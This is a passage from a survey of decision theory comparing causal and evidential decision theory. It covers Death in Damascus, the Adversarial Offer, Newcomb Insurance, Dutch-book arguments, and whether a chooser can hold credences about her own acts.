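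The two halves in this comparison mean different things. A chooser who buys the coin really expects to survive half the time. One who picks a city herself expects to survive one time in ten if Death's accuracy is 0.9, and almost never if Death is as accurate as Ahmed supposes. At 0.9, an evidentialist would pay up to 0.4 for the coin. Soares and Levinstein take the case to support their functional decision theory, which treats Death's forecast as depending on the chooser's decision procedure ("A predictor that simulates the chooser, and perfect accuracy").

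Lu defends CDT's recommendation not to pay a merchant to randomize, since the chooser has no reason to pay if she can randomize in her head or with her own coin. Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can foresee how she breaks a tie but not how the merchant's coin lands, and Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe this. Her past behaviour is a poor guide to how she will break the tie, because no one has survived an earlier meeting with Death. A simulation of her reasoning would reach the tie but not predict which city she picks, because her reasoning does not determine that.

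That last step doesn't follow. Something in her brain breaks the tie, and a simulation detailed enough to include it could predict the result even though she can't. Soares and Levinstein describe this as a "pseudo-random" coin, meaning that she can find no pattern in it but Death knows how it will land. Ahmed's Death is far-fetched, but its combination of powers is coherent.

Lu also argues that even if such a Death is possible, refusing the coin is right. He compares two goalkeepers who each save 99 per cent of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot at the last instant and leaves a small scar on her hand. If the goalkeeper watches her muscles as she kicks, she should use the gadget. If he chooses a side when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score. He suspects that people who would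 buy Ahmed's coin are imagining the first goalkeeper. But a kicker who faces the second one and trusts his record expects to score one time in a hundred without the gadget and half the time with it. Anyone who wanted the coin for that reason will also want the gadget, so the comparison doesn't settle the disagreement.

In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz (2017) sorts the possibilities by what Death can foresee. The table gives his figures for the average payoff to followers of each theory, with survival worth 1 and a fee of d.

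| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 0.5 | 0.5 − d |
| The coin only | 0.5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 0.5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The second row is unfair to EDT, because an evidentialist who rates the cities equal also has to break a tie, and she might do as well as the causalist if Death can't foresee tie-breaks. For Ahmed's case, in the third row, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends being undecided between the cities.

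Schwarz's argument depends on the value of the status quo. Skyrms's models normally value an undecided state at the average of the acts' values, which is 0.5 here. But if Death foresees the tie-break, an undecided chooser can be certain that she will die, so her state is worth 0. Going to either city, at 0.5, then looks better than remaining undecided, so indecision is not an equilibrium. There is no other equilibrium either. If she is certain that she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves the fee. Schwarz finds this a little awkward, but suggests that CDT might give no verdict, or might rank unstable states by what the chooser would expect in each, which would put buying the coin first.

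He adds that using the coin is less obviously right when she must give up more for it. EDT may still recommend using it if she must give up both her arms. But a chooser who is confident that she will use the coin must also think that she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms.

Schwarz's correction applies to the original story as well as to Ahmed's case. If the status quo is worth what the chooser really expects, then with an accuracy of 0.9, being undecided is worth 0.1 and each city is worth 0.5. A credence of 1/2 is still the only self-consistent one, but deliberation would no longer settle there. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also objects to how Arntzenius's approach calculates expected utility in many unstable problems, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*,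 regards the right causalist response to pure decision instability as an open problem.

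## Bets against the predictor

In Death in Damascus, CDT overstates the chooser's prospects in both cities, which does little harm while she is only comparing them with each other. But if she is offered a bet, she can refuse it and keep her money. She then compares the bet's overstated value with a sum she is sure of, and can lose money by accepting a bet she should have refused.

### The Adversarial Offer

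*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each to a buyer, who may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if he expected her to buy neither. The buyer and seller both believe that his predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and she has no randomizing device that he cannot predict.

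If she buys a box, the probability that he foresaw it and left that box empty is 0.75. Her expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25. Declining costs nothing, so EDT recommends it.

CDT uses her unconditional credences about the prediction. Let q1 and q2 be her credences that he predicted she would buy box 1 and box 2, and q0 her credence that he predicted she would decline. Box 1 is full unless he predicted that she would buy it, so its chance of being full is q0 + q2. The chance for box 2 is q0 + q1. These chances add up to 1 + q0, so at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of being full. Under CDT, the contents of that box are therefore worth at least $1.50, and buying it is worth at least $0.50. CDT therefore never recommends declining, whatever her credences are.

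A buyer who follows CDT and knows it therefore cannot consistently be certain that she will decline. If she were certain, she would be at least 75 per cent sure that each box was full, so buying would look better than declining. The table gives CDT's values, assuming that the seller's accuracy is 0.75 for each of the three acts and that his errors are split evenly between the other two.

| The buyer's view of what she will do | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of declining | Her expected result |
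|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Certain to buy box 2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Certain to decline | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 | $0 |
| Equally likely to buy either box | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0 | −$0.25 |

None of the three acts is ratifiable, and only the last row is self-consistent.

A CDT buyer who accepts the seller's accuracy does not expect a profit. In the last row she expects to lose $0.25, although CDT values each box at $0.69. A common objection in online discussions is that a buyer cannot accept the seller's accuracy and still expect a profit, which is true but does not make her beliefs inconsistent. They are also consistent in Death in Damascus, where the same gap appears. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that she agrees with the seller as soon as she has paid, since she then thinks the box is worth less than a dollar. Her decision to act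 on the $0.69 still needs defending, because she could have declined to buy.

### Whether the buyer can toss a coin

If the buyer has a fair coin that the seller can't predict, she can use it to choose a box. The box she buys is then full with probability (1 + q0)/2, which is at least 1/2, so she gains at least $0.50 on average. As in Death in Damascus, using the coin makes CDT's estimate correct and the accuracy figure false.

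A defender of CDT might say that a true causalist is always unpredictable in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs very little skill. He would foresee half of her purchases just by guessing which box she will take. If he can do slightly better, he can put a little over $2 in the boxes instead of $3, such as $2.02 at an accuracy of 0.51. According to CDT, the better box is then worth at least a cent more than its price, while the seller makes about a cent per sale on average.

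People are usually predictable to that degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. The seller can predict exactly what a computer program will do if he can read its code, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program could not follow CDT.

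Letting the buyer toss a coin may not help her either. CDT never prefers tossing the coin to taking the better box, so at most she is indifferent between them, and a causalist who breaks ties alphabetically still loses money. If the seller always adds a cent to box 1, it is unclear whether she should be indifferent at all. However, a buyer who revises her credences as Skyrms describes would become slightly more likely to buy box 1, which would restore the tie.

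Ratifiability does require the buyer to toss the coin if the seller cannot predict the result, because no other option is then ratifiable. But the seller can make tossing it unratifiable too by leaving both boxes empty when he predicts that she will randomize, much as Nozick's Predictor does. Suppose he is also 75 per cent accurate about whether she will randomize. If she is certain that she will toss the coin, she thinks each box holds at most $0.75 on average and would rather keep her dollar. If she is certain that she will decline, she thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy one. No option is ratifiable, and an ordinary causalist who thinks the seller probably expected her to randomize may decline.

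Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a version in which the seller watches her and empties both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Randomizing now causes a loss, so CDT rejects it and she faces the original problem again. They think detecting that someone is randomizing is at least as realistic as predicting her choice. This version differs from the others because the seller acts after seeing part of what she does, but he still fills the boxes in advance for anyone who doesn't randomize.

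Cooper and colleagues describe a variant in which the seller runs a simulation of the buyer. If the simulated buyer takes a box, the seller puts $3 in the other one, and if she takes neither, he fills one at random. The best policy depends on whether the buyer and the simulation can randomize independently, even though the payoffs are the same in both cases. If they can, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which earns $0.50 on average. If they can't, the simulation always takes the same box as the buyer, so the best policy is to buy nothing.

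*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also argues against relying on independent randomization. It finds it odd for a theory of learning to depend on situations where an agent lacks it being rare, though it concedes that they may be. This is a reasonable standard for a general theory, but it leaves open how often a person who can flip a coin would meet a seller who could exploit her.

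### Paying to avoid the offer

The original offer costs the buyer money only on average, and a causalist may dispute which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. This extra choice comes before the purchase because, if she could instead return the box afterwards for a fee, she might foresee returning it and so not buy it.

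Under CDT, she should pay, because on Monday she treats her Tuesday purchase like any other future event. She knows that she will buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that she will lose $0.25 on average, so losing $0.20 instead is better. Yet she could have kept all her money by refusing on both days. An evidentialist on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the fault, if there is one, lies in Tuesday's choice.

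Defenders of CDT already accept that its recommendations can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends that an agent pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the Predictor examines her, but take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider that change easier to justify because she loses her influence over the opaque box in between. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made his prediction by Monday. All that changes is that a future choice becomes her present one. Schwarz discusses the case in *More troublesome sequential choices*, alongside a sequence of choices that Gallow published in the same year.

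CDT could be changed so that on Tuesday she follows the policy she would have committed to on Monday. She would then refuse to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on either day is a better policy. But the change has no effect on the original offer, which involves only one decision. It also makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a Predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box, but only because she had a choice about a peppermint before the scan.

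Another change drops the assumption that she has a single credence for each prediction. She considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Buying either box then looks like a loss, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that pays more on every distribution. Of the changes that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, this one preserves the most of CDT while avoiding the expected loss. Its drawback is that she can turn down both boxes even when she is certain that one of them is full.

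### Armstrong's repeated game

Stuart Armstrong independently described a similar game. A player may say "zero", say "one" or leave. If a Predictor correctly predicts her number, she loses 1 and plays again. Otherwise, she wins 3 and the game ends. Whatever she believes about the prediction, she must give at least one number a 50% or higher chance of differing from it, so under CDT saying that number is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Armstrong concludes that a CDT player will play against a perfect Predictor forever, because she can never learn that it is good at predicting her.

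After losing a hundred rounds, the bettor may be certain that the Predictor will foresee whatever number she says, and still think each number equally likely to be the one it has forecast. What she has learned doesn't change the values CDT assigns to her options in a single round.

It can affect them if she looks ahead. Suppose she expects a total of W from the later rounds. With an even chance of a match, playing now is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 + W), or 1 + W/2. This is below zero if she expects to lose more than 2 later, and in that case she leaves. Like the buyer on Monday, she can see that her future choices will cost her money, even though each is rational by CDT's standards when she makes it.

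### Newcomb Insurance

In a case from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After she has chosen, but before she opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it wasn't, she wins $75 or loses $25.

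| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes | Expected payoff at R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 | $105 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$5 |

Once the agent has made her choice, she is 90 per cent sure that the Predictor foresaw it. Betting that the Predictor was right has an expected value of $15, and betting that it was wrong has an expected value of −$15, so under both CDT and EDT she should bet that it was right.

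If she knows in advance that she will do this, CDT assigns a value of 200q − 75 to taking one box and 25 to taking both, where q is her credence that the Predictor forecast one box. Taking one box is better when q is above 1/2. An inclination to take one box raises q and an inclination to take both lowers it, so each inclination strengthens itself. Either firm choice is therefore self-consistent, unlike in Death in Damascus, where each inclination undermines itself.

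Both of these sequences are dominated. Whatever the forecast, taking one box and betting that the Predictor was right pays $50 less than taking both and betting that it was wrong. Taking both and betting that it was right likewise pays $50 less than taking one and betting that it was wrong. A familiar argument for two-boxing is that a one-boxer could have done better whatever the Predictor did. Ahmed argues that this cannot count against EDT if CDT permits a sequence of choices with the same defect.

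In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the two cases differ because a person can control only her present choice. When she chooses her boxes, her later bet is like another agent's act. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, the better plan in Newcomb Insurance requires changing both choices, and she can change only one at each stage.

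If she could choose her boxes and her bet together, CDT would recommend a plan that includes betting that the Predictor was wrong. But CDT ranks taking both boxes and making that bet as the best plan only while she expects to take one box. With q at 0.9, CDT values this plan at $155. If she adopts it and knows that she has, q falls to 0.1 and the plan is worth −$5. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* uses this point to argue against the principle that each step of the best plan should still look best when the time comes to take it. Once she has taken both boxes, she no longer has the beliefs that made the plan attractive.

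Combining the choices therefore makes the problem unstable. The only self-consistent state is an even split between one-boxing and two-boxing, with a bet against the Predictor either way. Both plans are worth $75 according to CDT, but the agent expects only $35 with R fixed at 0.9.

Schwarz distinguishes two kinds of almost perfect Predictor. If the Predictor can foresee only that she will be undecided, the two forecasts are equally likely whatever she ends up doing, and the state really is worth $75. If it can also foresee how her indecision ends, she will almost certainly lose the bet, and the state is worth only $25. For this case he finds another equilibrium, an even split between the two plans that bet on the Predictor's being right. The split is worth $75, and it passes Schwarz's test because no single plan looks better than what she expects from her present state. Self-consistency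 in the sense used here requires comparing the plans with one another, and the split fails because CDT values each plan in it at $25 and each of the other two at $75.

He prefers a form of CDT that selects the best equilibrium. When she makes the choices separately, it recommends taking one box and then betting that the Predictor was right, which yields about $125. Schwarz adds a fair coin that the Predictor cannot foresee and finds that she would be worse off if she could settle both choices at once. Her only rational plan would be to toss the coin and bet that the Predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. The extra control gives her less reason to expect $100 in the opaque box, since she can no longer intend to take one box and be confident that the money is there.

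Gallow raised a harder case in reply. A person picks box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box, with A following C. The Predictor has predicted which box she will end up with, left that box empty, and put $100 in the next one and a demand that she pay $100 in the third. Suppose she has picked A and is sure the Predictor is right. If x is her credence that she will keep A, the expected value in dollars is 100x − 100 for keeping it and 100x − 60 for exchanging it. Under CDT she should exchange whatever x is, so she pays $60 for an empty box. Schwarz answers that she should keep her box if she picked it in a way the Predictor could not foresee. If the Predictor could foresee it, he agrees that she must exchange, and he finds the case worrying.

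### Can anyone run Newcomb Insurance?

Neal thinks ordinary methods of prediction can produce Newcomb's problem, but he argues that they could not produce Newcomb Insurance. A Predictor could still sort people into categories and be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers overall, but it would have to collect its data from people who knew about the bet, since the bet affects what they choose. The difficulty is condition (k), which says that the chooser should apply the accuracy figure to herself whatever she knows about her own deliberation.

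In Newcomb Insurance, someone who uses CDT to compare whole plans keeps finding reasons to change her mind, whereas someone who leans towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem finds none. Neal imagines her in front of a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but she doesn't know exactly when time will run out. Whenever the display has shown "1" for a while, she becomes more confident that she will take one box, so she switches to "2", and soon afterwards she switches back. Her final choice depends on when the clock stops, so it is effectively random.

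If the Predictor can't foresee that moment, she can satisfy at most the weaker condition (k'). As with the drum of tickets, her p must then be at least R or at most 1 − R, and the same limits apply to q. Betting on the Predictor makes sense only if R is above 3/4, so q must be above 3/4 or below 1/4. But she keeps switching only if her two plans are tied, which requires q to be 1/2.

Adding money to the transparent box can't make the plans tie at a q below 1/4 without removing Ahmed's puzzle. If the box holds b dollars, the plans tie at q = 1/2 − b/200, so b would have to exceed 50. But then taking one box and betting that the Predictor was wrong no longer dominates taking both and betting that it was right, as the puzzle requires.

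The only alternative is for the Predictor to foresee the button presses themselves. Neal points out that these presses might depend on a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. He concludes that even an accuracy of 0.8 would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts. The section "A predictor that simulates the chooser, and perfect accuracy" covers such simulations.

The argument applies to people who compare whole plans. Someone who expects to bet that the Predictor is right, and chooses her boxes with that bet in mind, has two stable options. Her initial belief about the forecast determines which she takes, and that belief might well differ between categories of people. Neal doubts that a careful thinker would let a first impression decide, but people who do would be no harder to sort than the players in his own version of Newcomb's problem.

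Neal leaves open whether his conclusion applies to the Adversarial Offer. The buyer there is similarly torn between two boxes, but the seller needs an accuracy only slightly above 1/2. The rock-paper-scissors program suggests that people who try to be unpredictable can often be predicted by a larger margin over chance than the seller needs. But the program learns from a player's earlier moves, and a seller who meets a buyer only once has no such record.

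### A Dutch book against CDT

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* aims at a more general result. Demski argues that a person whose causal and evidential expectations differ will accept bets that guarantee a loss, and he begins with Death in Damascus. The chooser is at the self-consistent credence of 1/2, and a bookmaker offers her two bets:

1. As she chooses her city, she may pay 1 unit of utility for a ticket that pays 3 if she survives. The ticket is part of her choice, so CDT uses causal expectations and gives survival a probability of 0.5. The ticket looks worth 1.5, a gain of 0.5.
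2. Just after she has chosen, and before she learns anything else, the bookmaker offers her 0.5 if she will pay him 3 should she survive. The choice is now in the past, so she uses her ordinary credence in surviving. If Death is 90 per cent accurate, this is 0.1. She expects to pay 0.3, a gain of 0.2.

| | She survives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +2 | −1 |
| Second bet | −2.5 | +0.5 |
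| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

She will take the first bet even if she foresees the second. The bookmaker will offer the second whether or not she takes the first, so CDT still counts the first as a gain of 0.5. The scheme therefore avoids the problem with letting a buyer return her box. The bets are also the same in both cities, so they don't break the tie between the cities.

The scheme doesn't work in Newcomb's problem against a causalist who is certain that she will take both boxes. CDT and EDT give that act the same value and differ only about one-boxing, to which she gives probability zero. In 2020, Demski published a revised argument that uses a bet on a single act and requires only that the chooser give that act a positive probability.

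Suppose she gives one-boxing a probability of 0.001, and the Predictor is 90 per cent accurate about each act. Her q is then 0.1008, so CDT values one-boxing at $100,800, while EDT values it at $900,000. Before she decides, the bookmaker sells her a contract that applies only if she takes one box. It pays her winnings minus $100,800, so she receives $899,200 if the box is full and owes him $100,800 if it is empty. Conditional on taking one box, she expects the contract to bring her $799,200. Since she gives one-boxing a probability of only 0.001, the contract is worth about $799 to her in advance, and she pays $200 for it.

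As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void and the $100 is profit. If she takes one, her expected winnings under CDT are exactly $100,800, so the contract again looks worthless. So she sells it whichever act she chooses, and loses $100 overall.

Demski argues that the agent can't defend selling the contract as a response to new information. Nothing happens between the two offers except that she considers her options. Even if she did learn something, she could foresee that she would sell the contract whatever she learned, so she should not have paid $200 for it. The bookmaker has no advantage over her either, because he needs to know only her credences, not what she will choose.

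### Where the small probability comes from

The bookmaker can extract less as the act becomes less probable, and nothing if its probability is zero. Demski has often justified a positive probability by supposing that the agent occasionally acts at random, as some learning programs do to try every option. He later relied less on this assumption, and also suggested that realistic agents seldom know for certain what they will do. CDT is meant to advise those agents too, including ones who don't always follow it.

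The bet in Newcomb's problem works poorly if it relies on random acts. Suppose the chooser takes one box only when a random device makes her do so. If the Predictor cannot foresee the device, her one-boxing is no evidence of what was forecast. EDT's value for one box then falls to about $100,000, the same as CDT's, and the contract is worth nothing from the start. If the Predictor can foresee the device, the two values differ, but she may still avoid the loss. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that she decides what to do only when the device does not intervene. In those cases she sells a worthless contract for $100. When the device makes her take one box, she still holds the contract, and it pays her well on average. Demski replied that his target is what CDT recommends for each act, not the behaviour of a particular program.

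The exchange under *Dutch-Booking CDT* includes a case without a Predictor. An agent slightly prefers a left-hand path to a right-hand one and will go right only if a cosmic ray disrupts its decision. Going right loses the agent 10, and being hit by the ray loses it 1,000. CDT therefore values the right-hand path at −10, while EDT values it at −1,010 because going right is evidence of the ray. A large bet on going right could make that path the better choice, and taking it would then no longer be evidence of the ray.

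Demski responds with very small bets. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the agent will pay a millionth of a unit beforehand for a ticket that pays 2 if it goes right and the ray hits. While deciding to go left, it will sell an identical ticket for a tenth of a millionth. The two tickets cancel, so it loses nine-tenths of a millionth in every case.

This example also shows how an agent might escape. It accepts the second bet only because it treats the decision to go left as a guarantee that it will go left. If it allows for the ray, the second bet has an expected loss of two millionths, and it should refuse. Someone who might reach for the wrong box in Newcomb's problem can refuse to sell her contract for the same reason, provided her slips are the only source of the 0.001. She cannot escape the bets in Death in Damascus this way, because her uncertainty there is about which city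 she will choose, not about whether she will carry out her choice.

Demski takes the revised argument to show that causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act with positive probability. He does not conclude that EDT is right, and he allows for a version of CDT that meets this requirement. The argument also assumes that a person will price bets on her own acts as she would any other bet. "A chooser with no probabilities for her own choice" examines this assumption.

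## A chooser with no probabilities for her own choice

Demski's bookmaker can exploit a causalist only if she puts a price on bets about her own choice. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, in a 1977 paper, and Isaac Levi, in works from 1989 onwards, hold that she should not assign the probabilities she would use to set that price. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The restriction applies only to the acts she is choosing between, while she is choosing. Other people may assign probabilities to her acts, and Levi lets her assign them to her own later choices.

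In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, so a causalist who is certain that she will take both boxes would not be facing a choice. The strong thesis is that she gives her options no probabilities, which rules out every value of p, including the 1/2 at which deliberation settles in Death in Damascus.

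### A bet on a glass of wine

Spohn and Levi start from the idea that the bets a person will accept reveal her credences. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain should pay up to $1.50 for a ticket worth $15 if it rains. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth $4 more to her. She will probably order white, so let her credence that she will order red be 0.1. A friend offers her one of two tickets that pay only if she orders red (the prices come from an example of Rabinowicz's).

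| Price | Pays if she orders red | Price ÷ payment | Net gain if she orders red | Her best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | Buy the ticket and order red |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | Refuse the ticket and order white |

With a credence of 0.1 that she will order red, she should expect to lose $8.50 on the first ticket and $3.40 on the second. But if she buys the first and orders red, she ends up $1 better off than if she orders white with no ticket. Both tickets have the same odds, so whether she accepts one depends on its net gain, not the odds. Spohn concludes that her bets on her own act do not reveal a probability for it.

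Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is sure to order red once she holds the ticket. If she buys it and orders white, she loses $10. She should buy it only if her probability of then ordering red is above 10/11. If she is certain that she will order red, her certainty violates the weak thesis.

The argument also works without certainty. Before the offer, she thought it unlikely that she would order red. Once the $10 ticket is available, she thinks it likely, so her willingness to buy can't measure the credence she had before. Rabinowicz accepts this, but he concludes only that credences and betting rates can differ. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives an example that involves no choice between options. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, even though a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would remove that confidence by keeping him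 awake with worry.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not affect the diner's motives. The diner agrees to either buy or sell a ticket that pays $15 if she orders red wine, and she orders before learning which side of the bet she has. Suppose she has no idea which side she will get and judges the deal by the side with the lower expected value. If her credence that she will order red is 0.1, she accepts only at a price of $1.50. At $3, buying would have an expected loss of $1.50. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that by other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, the diner would decline. The example still shows that a credence in her own act can have some connection with betting.

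In Levi's argument, the chooser prefers to order white and is offered a ticket that pays $15 if she does. She can buy it for $14.99, order white and gain a cent, so she should pay any price up to $15. If her credence that she will order white equals the highest price she would pay divided by the $15 payout, she is certain that she will order white. Levi counts an act as available only if the person regards it as a serious possibility, so red is no longer available. Decision theory then rules out nothing, because every available act is already acceptable. Levi avoids this result by giving up the chooser's credences about her own acts.

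Rabinowicz objects that the diner might be willing to buy the ticket and order white, but not to buy the ticket by itself. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to both change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, someone who is only 90 per cent sure of ordering white should not pay more than $13.50 for the ticket. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a diner who controls both her purchase and her order cannot have this doubt. If she has it, he thinks, she is predicting her order rather than choosing it.

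This answer does not allow for a diner who controls her order but has not yet worked out which wine she prefers. Hájek points out that someone can be certain she will choose rationally and still need to find out which choice is rational. He adds that even if she is certain to order white, she can order red. Likewise, a causalist who is certain she will take both boxes could take only one, and she can use CDT to work out what she would lose by doing so.

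Levi concedes in the 2007 article that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He claims only that other act credences are useless in deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn had a simpler argument for the same conclusion. A person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so its probability plays no part in the decision. This is true of the diner when there is no ticket, because white is worth $4 more to her whatever she expects to order.

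Rabinowicz answers that an idle probability does no harm, and that it may save her from thinking at length about a drink she will almost certainly not order. Such probabilities also explain why a person in Death in Damascus keeps changing her mind. Spohn replied to him privately that this treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which is entirely different. Hájek's stronger answer is that CDT seems to need act credences whenever a person thinks her acts are correlated with the facts that determine their value. In Death in Damascus with a fixed accuracy, her credence p about where she will go determines her credence q about where Death is, and q determines what each city is worth to her, so Spohn's claim is false there.

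James Joyce replied to Levi in a 2002 article. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes it at length. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks a chooser needs act credences to see her acts as under her control, because she must believe that deciding on red would lead her to order it. These credences are also unusual because they help to make themselves true. Her growing confidence that she will decide on red is itself evidence that she will. Joyce later concluded that a free agent who is deliberating may ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis.

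Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Frank Ramsey, who based degrees of belief on betting in the 1920s, treated it only as an intention. On Ramsey's approach, a bet on the diner's own order is an extra reward for ordering that wine. The $10 ticket is in effect a $5 discount on red, so offering it to her would not measure how strongly she expects to order red.

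Liu and Price's own version of the thesis, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), relies on a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the weather, not at her own mind. Similarly, when she asks herself what she will do, she normally considers what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order toast this morning. The second question makes little sense while he is still answering the first. In odd cases, someone can predict her own action without deciding on it. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a volunteer predicts that she will go for a walk at lunchtime because neuroscientists who have put a chip in her brain tell her that they will send her on one.

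Liu and Price exclude only a forecast that the chooser bases on evidence about herself while she is deciding. They allow a credence that comes from earlier, tentative deliberation. If the diner has provisionally settled on white and then reconsiders, she may remember being fairly confident that she would choose white. Their view is therefore compatible with Skyrms's step-by-step model, in which each provisional inclination supplies a new p.

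Hájek objects that on the strong thesis a person's credences would vanish when she starts deliberating and return when she stops, although she may have learned nothing. The thesis would also prevent the diner from judging that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Liu and Price reply that anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs has gaps in her credences. A detective who is still thinking through new evidence, for example, has no settled credence that the butler did it. The comparison shows that such gaps are ordinary, but no one needs the detective's credence until she has finished thinking. The traveller in Damascus needs q in order to decide, so her gap comes at the one time when CDT requires it.

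### What remains of R and q

Without p, the chooser cannot use the formula q = pR + (1 − p)(1 − R). She can still accept R as two conditional probabilities, one for each act, if she treats conditional probability as basic. EDT uses no other probabilities, so it still favours one box in Newcomb's problem.

Levi nevertheless denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He describes the Predictor's accuracy as the probability of each choice given the forecast. To turn this into the probability of each forecast given the choice, the chooser needs q, which together with Levi's accuracy determines p. His objection is sound for accuracy given the prediction, but it fails if the problem specifies accuracy given the act, as Neal's definition does. Levi himself accepts theories that weigh consequences by their probability given the act.

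CDT faces more difficulty. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis must cover any event whose probability depends on the act. The forecast is such an event, and q and R together fix p at (q + R − 1)/(2R − 1), as in the opening section. So a chooser who has a definite q and accepts R for her own case has a definite p, even if she has never thought about it. Spohn and Levi accept that the ban extends to events that depend on the act. To have no p, the chooser must give up q or R.

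In the table, q = 0.7 means a credence of 0.7 that the Predictor forecast one box, or that Death's book names Aleppo.

| What she accepts | Her p | CDT in Newcomb's problem | CDT in Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.9 for each act, no q | None | Both boxes | No verdict |
| q = 0.7, no R | None | Both boxes | Stay |
| R = 0.9 and q = 0.7 | 0.75 | Both boxes | Stay, although she is 75 per cent sure that she will go |

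In Newcomb's problem, dominance lets her do without q, although she can no longer say how much she expects to win.

In Death in Damascus, staying is worth q, the probability that Death's book names Aleppo, and going to Aleppo is worth 1 − q, so CDT cannot compare the cities until the chooser has a value for q. She might take it from the book's past entries. If the book named Aleppo for 70 per cent of earlier travellers, staying is worth 0.7 and going is worth 0.3. But if she also believes that the book is right nine times in ten whichever city she chooses, her chance of surviving in Damascus is only 0.1. She can defend the 0.7 as a forecast of her survival only by treating her choice as unrelated to the entry, and so ignoring Death's skill at prediction.

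She could instead accept every q compatible with R = 0.9, from 0.1 to 0.9. CDT then needs another rule to choose an act. If she compares acts by their worst expected value, as she did with the two-sided wine bet, each city is worth 0.1 and Ahmed's coin is still worth 0.5. She would then pay up to 0.4 for the coin, as an evidentialist would. Levi would reject even this range, because each q in it implies a probability distribution over her options, and he holds that no such distribution is permissible.

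The strong thesis therefore removes the conflict between p and R by removing p. But when no act is dominant, CDT requires a value for q, and the thesis leaves the chooser without one. If she takes a definite q from elsewhere, she either restores p or has to stop applying R to herself.

### A chooser who knows her habits

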